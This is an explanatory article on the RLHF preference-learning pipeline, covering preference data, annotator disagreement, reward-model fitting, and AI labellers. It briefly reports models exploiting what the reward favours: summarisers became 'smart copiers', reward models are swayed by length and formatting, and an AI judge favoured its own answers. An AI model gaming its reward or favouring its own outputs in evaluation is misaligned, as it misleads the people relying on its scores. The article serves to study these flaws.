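# The three-step preference learning pipeline: preference data, reward model and proximal policy optimisation

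## What the pipeline does and where it came from

The three-step preference learning pipeline trains an AI model on human judgements of its output. People compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and scores new answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. Researchers usually call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it in 2022 to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the pipeline as the widely accepted recipe around the time ChatGPT came out, though developers have since added many more stages.

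### Why people compare answers instead of writing them

Many tasks have no formula for success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer who writes a reward function for either job will probably produce a rough approximation, and the robot can then score well without doing what anyone wanted. A person watching the robot can tell good work from bad. Similarly, nobody can write a function that returns the quality of an explanation, but most readers can say which of two explanations they find better.

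A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that this goal differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In one of their examples, GPT-3 responded to a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog by writing three more story requests instead of a story.

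The pipeline normally starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of those answers. This is usually enough to make a text predictor respond to instructions.

But imitation has limits. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, note that its training objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also trains the model to imitate every example in the dataset, including the poor ones. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) adds that imitation cannot take a system significantly beyond human performance. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,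 a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, observe that good written answers are expensive, and that there is rarely one correct response when it comes to qualities such as tone or creativity. Comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

A model might give two responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Response A reads: "Air molecules scatter blue light much more strongly than red light, so blue light reaches your eyes from every part of the sky." Response B reads: "Sunlight is a mixture of all the colours of the rainbow. When it enters the atmosphere it meets molecules of nitrogen and oxygen, which scatter some colours more than others. Blue light has the longest wavelength of the visible colours, so it scatters the most and fills the whole sky."

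A is short and correct. B is longer and gets the wavelength wrong. Blue light scatters strongly because its wavelength is *short*. Of the four annotators who compare the answers, three prefer A and one prefers B. None has to write an explanation. An annotator who does not know the physics could easily miss the mistake.

### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is higher when the room is close to the target temperature.

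A language model already is a policy in this sense. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

The prompt $x$ is the state, the response $y$ is the action, and the reward $r(x, y)$ is a number for how good the response is for that prompt. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward over the prompts in a dataset.

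This is a reduced form of reinforcement learning. The next prompt comes from the dataset regardless of the model's response, whereas each action in a video game changes what happens next. One prompt and one response therefore make up a complete episode. Lambert also notes that, unlike in the standard set-up, the policy starts as a capable pretrained model rather than with random behaviour, and a learned model, rather than the environment, supplies the reward. Implementations also divide the response into smaller steps. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, treat each token as a separate time step, but the reward model still scores only the finished summary.

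### KL divergence

Training against a learned reward can carry a policy a long way from where it began, so the pipeline needs a measure of how far it has moved. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before PPO:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

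Suppose that a model can give only responses A and B to the sky prompt. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

$$0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193$$

If training had changed nothing, both ratios would equal 1, so both logarithms and the divergence would equal 0. Swapping the two models changes the divergence to 0.223. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it one.

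The pipeline puts the new policy first in the divergence, so the value is large when the policy favours responses that had little probability under the reference model. If the reference model had given B a probability of 0.01 and training had raised it to 0.5, the divergence would be 1.61, more than eight times the figure above.

A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so engineers sample responses from the policy and average the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to each one. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL term like this to restrain training.

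### The three steps and what passes between them

The pipeline begins with a fine-tuned model and a set of prompts. The model generates the first answers for people to compare. It is also the starting point for the policy, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model.

1. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt. This step takes in prompts and sampled responses, and it produces preference pairs: a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that the annotator chose. The sky prompt yields four such labels, three for A and one for B.

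2. Engineers fit the reward model to the preference pairs. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training adjusts it so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely a person is to choose one response over the other, an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model. In the sky example A should end up with the higher score, but not by an enormous margin, since one annotator in four disagreed.

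3. PPO trains the policy against the reward model. This step takes in prompts without any human labels. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, a KL penalty reduces the score if the policy has moved away from the reference model, and PPO updates the policy. After many rounds the result is the finished model.

Only the reward model passes from the second step to the third. PPO has no access to the annotators or their reasons, so if the reward model has learned to favour long answers, PPO will train the policy to write long answers.

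A team can also repeat the cycle by sampling responses from the new policy, collecting fresh comparisons, refitting the reward model and running PPO again. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, although most of their comparisons came from models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning.

Published accounts describe the same work but count the steps differently. The list above follows Stiennon and colleagues, who start with a fine-tuned policy and then name three steps: collect comparisons, learn a reward model, and optimise the policy. The better-known diagram of InstructGPT also has three steps, but its first is supervised fine-tuning and its second covers both the comparisons and the reward model. Liu and colleagues use "three-stage pipeline" for the version that includes fine-tuning and "two-stage RLHF" for reward modelling followed by policy optimisation. Fine-tuning is arguably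 a precondition rather than a step, because the pipeline can run without it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained several of their summarisation models directly from a pretrained model, without any example summaries.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Researchers had been experimenting with reinforcement learning from human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, mostly on small problems. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Their annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the clip with the better behaviour. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained against it.

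The reward model made this affordable. An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to rate all of it would be too expensive. With a learned reward, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but with feedback from real people it never got past the first level of Qbert. The most persuasive result was on a task with no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour to provide. The team used two older algorithms instead of PPO: advantage actor-critic for the games and trust region policy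 optimisation for the robots.

Two years later Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language, using a version of the model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained it with PPO and subtracted a KL penalty from the reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence described in the previous section, so the penalty grows as the policy drifts.

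Simple changes of style required very little data. After 5,000 human choices, each a pick of the best of four continuations, labellers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% of the time for vivid description. In summarisation, the models trained on 60,000 labels became what the team called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. This was not quite what the researchers wanted, but the pipeline optimised for labellers' choices, and labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on the Reddit posts. They probably did so because the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and because some labellers checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

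Stiennon and colleagues returned to the Reddit posts with larger models and supervised the labelling much more closely. They trained the labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. Part of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries, but adjusting for length lowered the preference rate by only about five percentage points.

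Labelling took thousands of hours, and the team could not put the same effort into high-quality written summaries for a supervised model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that preference training beat fine-tuning on the available summaries, but it does not show that an hour spent comparing summaries is more useful than an hour spent writing them.

InstructGPT extended the pipeline from a single task to almost any request a customer might make. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and took most of the reward modelling prompts and all of the PPO prompts from users of OpenAI's service.

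| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | Example answers |
| Comparisons and reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses per prompt |
| PPO | 31,144 | Nothing beyond the prompts |

Ranking made labelling more efficient, because ranking four responses gives 6 preference pairs and ranking nine gives 36. The PPO step also took little compute. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, it used 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

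Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

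The well-known 85% figure combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Comparing InstructGPT with the fine-tuned model alone better shows what the reward model and PPO contributed. InstructGPT won that comparison 73% of the time, a smaller but still substantial gain. However, PPO on its own made the model worse at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the PPO stage.

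All of these percentages reflect the preferences of a particular group of contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. A separate set of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not simply adapted to the tastes of the people who trained it. Even so, the training labellers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, and to save money the team had most comparisons labelled by only one person each.

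## Building the preference dataset

The reward model learns about human preferences only from the pairs in its training data. Seemingly administrative decisions, such as where the prompts come from or whether annotators may use a search engine, can therefore change how the finished model behaves. Teams usually choose prompts, sample responses, write labelling guidelines, collect and check judgements, and then reduce the judgements to preference pairs.

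### Prompts and responses

Prompts can come from annotators or from real users. For *LLAMA 2*, Meta's annotators each wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses to it (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open dataset from NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations, across topics, languages and levels of complexity.

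Real conversations contain requests that an annotator would never think of, and many that a company would rather not handle. NVIDIA's annotators had to skip any task that contained personal information, a request for medical, legal or financial advice, or an unsafe request. Skipping these tasks protects the annotators and makes the data easier to publish, but a reward model trained on the data gets no direct evidence of what good medical advice looks like.

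The two responses need to differ enough for the annotator to choose between them. Touvron and colleagues sampled them from two variants of their model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. NVIDIA used 17 models from several companies and took the two responses to each prompt from different models.

Some pairs need no annotator. In mathematics, a program can check the final answers and pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Lambert also describes prompting a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then prompting it again without that condition. Both poems go into the dataset under the first prompt, and the one that follows the condition is the preferred response.

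### Guidelines

The guidelines define "better" for annotators. NVIDIA's guidelines are several pages long. Its annotators rate each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. They tick boxes for faults such as repetition or missing information, then choose the response they prefer and explain the choice in a sentence or two. They may look up facts with a search engine but may not use a chatbot.

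Small differences in these instructions carry through to the reward model. NVIDIA asked its coding annotators to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on their labels scored 54.8% on the coding questions in JudgeBench, a test of whether a judge can pick the correct response, compared with 66.7% for a model trained on all the English-language data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues think the coding-only model scored lower because JudgeBench counts only correctness. The lower score may therefore come from annotators following their guidelines.

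Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb might be helpful to the person who asked for them, but they would be unsafe. A preference label alone does not show that the preferred response is safe. In 35% of the safety comparisons, both responses were unsafe, and the preferred one was only the less bad of the two.

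### What each format records

Annotators can express a judgement in several ways, and each records something different.

| Format | What the annotator gives | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | The better of two responses | The direction of the preference | Its strength, and whether either response is good |
| Graded comparison | The better response, and by how much | Direction and strength | Whether either response is good |
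| Full ranking | An order for several responses | Many pairs for one reading of the prompt | The size of the gaps between responses |
| Absolute rating | A score for each response separately | Quality on a common scale | Small differences between responses with equal scores |

OpenAI used full rankings for InstructGPT, and the pairs from a full ranking all concern the same prompt. Touvron and colleagues instead chose two-way comparisons, mainly because these let them cover a wider variety of prompts.

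Meta also asked annotators to rate the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Its helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choices on 80.7% of the helpfulness comparisons marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better", which is little better than guessing. A binary label would have given both kinds of comparison the same weight.

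Annotators can record a tie only if the scale has a middle point. NVIDIA left it out to discourage annotators from staying neutral and to make them look harder for differences. Lambert notes that teams often reduce graded ratings to a winner and a loser before training, in which case the extra detail is useful only for checking the data.

Ratings miss fine distinctions that direct comparisons capture, even though subtracting one score from another also gives a comparison. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and graded comparisons for the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

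The team then trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, against 91.5 for plain comparisons and 92.7 for comparisons weighted by strength of preference. Training on ratings first and weighted comparisons afterwards gave 93.7. The gaps are small, and strong models already score near the maximum on RewardBench, so the choice of format probably matters less than the quality of the labels. The two formats seem to complement each other when a team can collect both.

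### From judgements to pairs

Both NVIDIA datasets use a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Three to five people label each pair of responses independently. The team keeps the three labels that are closest together and discards the pair if they differ by more than two points. Otherwise, it averages the three labels and rounds to the nearest whole number. The team excludes pairs that round to zero from reward model training because the annotators were split.

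In the sky example from the previous section, suppose the three annotators who prefer response A give −2, −2 and −1, and the one who prefers B gives 2. The three closest labels are −2, −2 and −1, and their average of −1.67 rounds to −2. The dataset then records that A is better, with no sign that anyone disagreed. With four separate labels, the reward model would have been trained on data in which A wins three times out of four.

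In this case the dissenter was wrong about the physics, so little is lost. But the filter removes careless labels and unusual opinions alike, so if the question had been about tone or humour, it would have removed a legitimate minority view.

Filtering also raises the reported agreement between annotators. NVIDIA measures agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Large disagreements count much more heavily than small ones. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw labels had a moderate kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest labels and dropping the most disputed 10% of tasks raised it to 0.843, and removing ties raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3-Preference reports 0.890, also after filtering. That figure shows that the remaining labels are consistent, but it gives little indication of how often people agree before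 filtering.

### Why collection follows the model

Llama 2 is the best-documented case of large-scale preference collection. Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons, mostly from conversations with several turns. Meta had planned to rely more on example answers, but after collecting 27,540, it found that its fine-tuned model often wrote responses as good as the annotators' own, so it moved their effort to comparisons.

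The comparisons arrived in weekly batches. The team used each batch to improve its reward models, then used those to train a better chat model. It then collected new comparisons of responses from the latest chat models. The team went through five versions this way. It set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. Reward model accuracy was still rising with more data when the project ended.

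Developers repeat the cycle because a reward model is most reliable on responses like the ones it was trained on, and the policy's responses change as it improves. A reward model trained only on clumsy answers with obvious mistakes may be unable to tell which of two fluent answers with subtle mistakes is better. Touvron and colleagues warn that the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly unless it is trained on fresh examples.

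Lambert calls preference data on-policy when the responses come from the current family of models. This is looser than the usual meaning in reinforcement learning, where the data for each update comes from the latest policy. He considers on-policy data important but admits the need for it is not well documented.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) ran PPO on the same starting policy with 17 different reward models. Most reasonably accurate reward models gave similarly good results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model had been built from a different starting model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the reward models with the best benchmark scores barely improved the policy.

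This supports keeping the reward model close to the policy, but it does not isolate the effect of fresh responses. HelpSteer3-Preference is a partial counterexample. None of the 17 models that generated its responses belonged to the Llama family, but the NVIDIA team built a reward model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and used it to train that same model with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. The trained model's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. A shared starting model may matter more than on-policy responses, at least for a single round of training.

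More direct tests come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for one round, either on each model's own responses or on an existing set of responses from other models. The same preference model labelled both sets. The figures are length-adjusted win rates against reference answers.

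| Model | Before training | Other models' responses | Its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3, the strongest of the three models, improved most when trained on its own responses, while the two weaker models did better with other models' responses. After a first round of training on other models' responses, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second round on its own responses, compared with 3.0 from a second round on other models' responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people like and later benefits from better examples near its own level.

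*InCo-DPO* (2025) found a similar pattern. A weak Mistral model learned more from a much stronger model's responses than from its own, but instruction-tuned models did not. The best source of responses also depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), on-policy pairs helped most with mathematics and coding, other models' responses helped most with creative writing and personal recommendations, and a mixture of the two worked better than either alone.

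These results apply only partly to the three-step pipeline. In DPO the policy learns only from the responses in the pairs, so a weak model that trains on its own output has no good examples to learn from. In PPO the policy keeps generating new responses. Still, a sensible plan for a new model is to start with varied public data and move to its own responses as it improves. Meta did roughly this, using open datasets to get its first reward models working and keeping them in the mix later.

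### Cost and openness

Buying human comparisons is expensive and hard to organise. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 and delivering data in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks calibrating the instructions, and a larger share of the data from those weeks is discarded. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be noticeably improving the model. If it isn't, the contract still runs, and the team has to keep collecting comparisons of responses from a model it does not trust.

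This timetable is partly due to on-policy collection. A team cannot collect comparisons a year ahead, because the model that should generate the responses does not exist yet. The team also has to book annotators for coding or mathematics weeks in advance. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that they never used for a final model.

Default contract terms for human preference data often forbid the buyer to publish it. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preferences.

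HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 tasks. It is more than four times the size of its predecessor but about one thirty-fifth the size of Meta's private collection.

| Part | Tasks | Extra requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | A relevant degree |

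More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, through two vendors.

### When annotators disagree

Even careful annotators often disagree. Apple (2025) checked random samples of the preference data behind its Apple Intelligence models and found that human graders differed on about 20 to 30% of it. They disagreed most often on subjective, difficult or obscure prompts, and graders who could not agree on a winner usually also had trouble judging how helpful each response was. OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers disagreed at a similar rate, about 27% of the time.

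To address this, Apple trained a separate reward model to predict how consistent the labels for a prompt would be, for example whether the preferred response would also have the higher helpfulness score. It then selected the prompts predicted to be most consistent from each group of similar prompts and used them for reinforcement learning. Compared with the company's previous set of text prompts, the new set improved results by 4% on Arena Hard and 7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Human graders' overall satisfaction rose by 1.3 to 2.0%.

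Apple compared two whole sets of prompts, so consistency may not account for all of the gain. The method also leaves out prompts that people disagree about instead of resolving the disagreement. If people disagree because they want different things, this makes training cleaner but gives the model less practice with those requests. NVIDIA's filtering has the same trade-off and costs more, because every task needs at least three annotators.

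### Length, formatting and flattery

Annotators tend to favour some features of a response that have little to do with its quality, and length is the easiest to measure. Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs in which one response was correct and the other contained an error. The model trained on the English-language data chose the correct response 84.6% of the time when both were concise. When the incorrect response was longer, the model's accuracy fell to 59.8%. In another comparison, between two long responses, adding headings, lists and bold text to the incorrect one lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 75.8%.

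The reward model trained on the multilingual data was much less sensitive. The same changes lowered its accuracy by 6.4 and 4.0 points. Both models started from the same language model, so the difference must come mainly from the data. Guidelines alone did not prevent the bias, since the English-language annotators were told to rate verbosity separately and to mark repetition and irrelevant material.

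Better curation of preference data seems to improve reward models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million public preference pairs and kept the 26 million that passed a mix of human and AI checks. On comparisons where the worse response had the more impressive style, their 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 86.5%, compared with 49.3% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. The new dataset was also hundreds of times larger than the earlier model's, so the improvement may not come entirely from better curation.

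Response order affects people less. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Some of that gap may be because stronger models happened to supply the second response more often. Randomising the order prevents any remaining bias from favouring one model.

Bias towards agreement with the user is harder to remove. Annotators may prefer a response that flatters them or confirms what they already believe, even if it is less accurate. Lambert observes that guidelines rarely cover this because people do not notice the weakness in themselves. He credits the researcher John Schulman with the suggestion that the person who writes a prompt should not judge the responses. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators judged responses to their own prompts, while NVIDIA's annotators judged answers to other people's prompts and could mark a response for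 failing to correct a false premise. Separating the roles makes long conversations difficult to collect, since they need someone to reply in real time. Lambert still lists the idea as an open research question.

### Who the annotators are

The annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference came from 77 countries and regions, but they were unevenly spread. In the general part, the largest in the dataset, 57.3% were in the United States, 16.9% in Britain and 10.8% in Canada, a total of 85%. For code, the biggest groups were in the United States, India and Egypt.

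Preference labels can vary with the vendor as well as the country. Annotators from Scale AI, who labelled the three English-language parts, usually said that one response was clearly better. Those from Translated, who labelled the multilingual part, gave many more ratings near the middle of the scale. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its workers to be decisive, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

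Recruiting fluent speakers extends a dataset to more languages, but it doesn't make the annotators representative of the people who will use the model. Collecting preferences from users themselves might solve this problem, and chatbots sometimes do so by showing two answers side by side and asking which is better. But many users click without reading.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to tell attentive users from careless ones. The system takes the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model and tracks each user's choices over time. An attentive user should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while a careless one will pick each about half the time. A statistical model uses this pattern to estimate how much to trust each user's labels. However, someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's style would look inattentive, so a method meant to broaden the pool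 of annotators could discount unusual tastes.

### Answers that are hard to judge

Mistakes like the one about wavelength in the sky example are much harder to spot in a long program or a mathematical proof. One response is to hire specialists. The NVIDIA team notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still doing so in 2025, even though they had the strongest AI models.

Giving annotators better tools also helps. Liu, Zeng and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks, then added preference pairs that the same annotators had checked under three sets of conditions.

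| What annotators had | Gain in reward model score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses only | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines written for it | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and code execution | 3.2 |

The annotators saw a different set of pairs each time. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could easily be noise. The third gain is too large to be noise. Unaided judgement added almost nothing, so a project that pays for labels but not for the time and tools needed to check facts may gain little from them.

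Liu, Zeng and colleagues let annotators consult AI assistants, provided that a person made the final decision, whereas NVIDIA banned their use. An assistant makes difficult answers easier to check, but a tired annotator may accept its output without checking it, and the label then doesn't reflect human judgement.

### Labels from AI models

Many teams use a language model instead of human annotators to judge responses. The model can score each response separately or compare two responses directly. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the judge scored every response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tested both methods against existing human labels and found that separate scores matched the labels more often than direct comparisons did. Separate scoring also stops the order of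 the responses from influencing the judge. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite position biases of 25 to 75% in AI judges from 2023.

The main attraction of labels from a model is price. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling 3,800 TikTok comments for hate speech cost $316 with human labellers and $4.10 with GPT-5.2, a ratio of about 77 to 1. Comparing two long answers would cost more with either, and specialists charge far more than the crowdworkers in this experiment, so the ratio for preference data could be very different.

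Whether the cheaper AI labels are as good as human labels depends on the task. AI judges come close to people when they have clear written criteria. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) found that a judge and human annotators agreed on 86.7% of decisions about whether a response broke a specific rule, while the annotators agreed with each other on 88.9%. On harder questions, an AI judge can appear to do better than people. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts to compare research reports and found that the judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. However, the test covered only ten pairs of reports.

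A judge can get such a result without having better taste than the experts. Suppose three people compare two responses and split two to one. A judge that sides with the majority agrees with two of the three people (67%), while only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees (33%). The judge looks twice as reliable because it never takes the minority view. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found a similar problem in tests on code summaries and commit messages, where combining human labels into a single verdict often made AI judges seem to match or surpass people.

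*EuroExec* (2026), which tested AI answers to business decisions, found another distortion. Its AI judge exaggerated the differences between models, scoring the best too high and the worst too low, which partly explains why it correlated with human evaluators better than they did with each other. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found the same overconfidence when three AI models repeated comparisons that medical specialists had made. The AI judges generally agreed with the specialists about the best system but ranked the others differently. On a scale from −1 (a complete reversal) to 1 (perfect agreement), the average correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.2 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers.

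A reward model trained on labels like these can inherit their errors. Self-preference would push the policy towards the judge's style, and exaggerated margins would make the reward model overconfident. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) also found that the qualities AI models associate with engaging answers did not reliably match what engaged people on real platforms, perhaps because the models put too much weight on explicit logical structure. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of quality, but the mismatch suggests that AI labels can be consistent and still be systematically wrong about what people respond to.

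Discarding pairs on which judges disagree removes some, but not all, of the doubtful labels. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) kept only the pairs of grammar corrections on which three AI judgements were unanimous. Where human annotators had reached a consensus, the labels matched it for 77.4% of the retained pairs, compared with 57.9% of the pairs on which the judgements differed.

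AI judges also filter preference pairs better when they are shown similar pairs that people have already labelled. In the Skywork experiments, filtering public pairs with AI judges alone raised the reward model's score by just 0.1 points, and showing the judges human-labelled examples added another 0.9. Human checking raised the score by 2.3 points. Liu, Zeng and colleagues therefore used human annotators to guide the labelling of roughly the first million pairs, concentrating on cases that the current reward model got wrong, and left the remaining tens of millions to AI judges and reward models.

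In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the original reward model, but a model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best previous open model, which was almost nine times larger. Commercial developers probably combine human and AI labels in a similar way, but Lambert reports that the balance in the latest models is unknown.

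## Fitting the reward model

A preference pair records which of two responses a person chose, but PPO needs a numerical score for each individual response. Engineers therefore assume a formula that links scores to choices, then adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

### The loss

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength $p$, which must be positive, and sets the chance that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ at

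$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons out of four. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so engineers write each strength as $e^r$ and train the network to output the score $r$. For responses A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(A)}$ gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}} = \sigma(r(A) - r(B))$$

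The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. In the sky example, three out of four annotators preferred A. A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, so the gap should be $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Scores of 1.3 for A and 0.2 for B would fit.

Solving for the gap by hand works for one pair, but a reward model has to use the same parameters for every prompt, including prompts it has never seen. Training therefore looks for the parameters that give the whole set of labels the highest probability. If the labels are independent, that probability is a product with one factor per label. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

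$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Some papers write the same quantity as $\log(1 + e^{r(x, y_r) - r(x, y_c)})$. The table gives its value for three possible gaps in the sky example.

| A's score minus B's | Predicted chance of A | Loss on a label for A | Loss on a label for B | Average over the four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.56 |
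| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.80 |

The average loss is lowest at the gap where the model's probabilities match the vote shares. Each label for A pushes the gap up in proportion to the probability the model gives B, which is 0.25 at the best fit. Each label for B pushes it down in proportion to the probability of A, which is 0.75. The three labels for A therefore balance the one label for B.

If the team had discarded the dissenting label, as NVIDIA's filter would have done, only labels for A would remain, and the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. A model trained for long enough on such data can become far more confident than the annotators were.

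### The architecture

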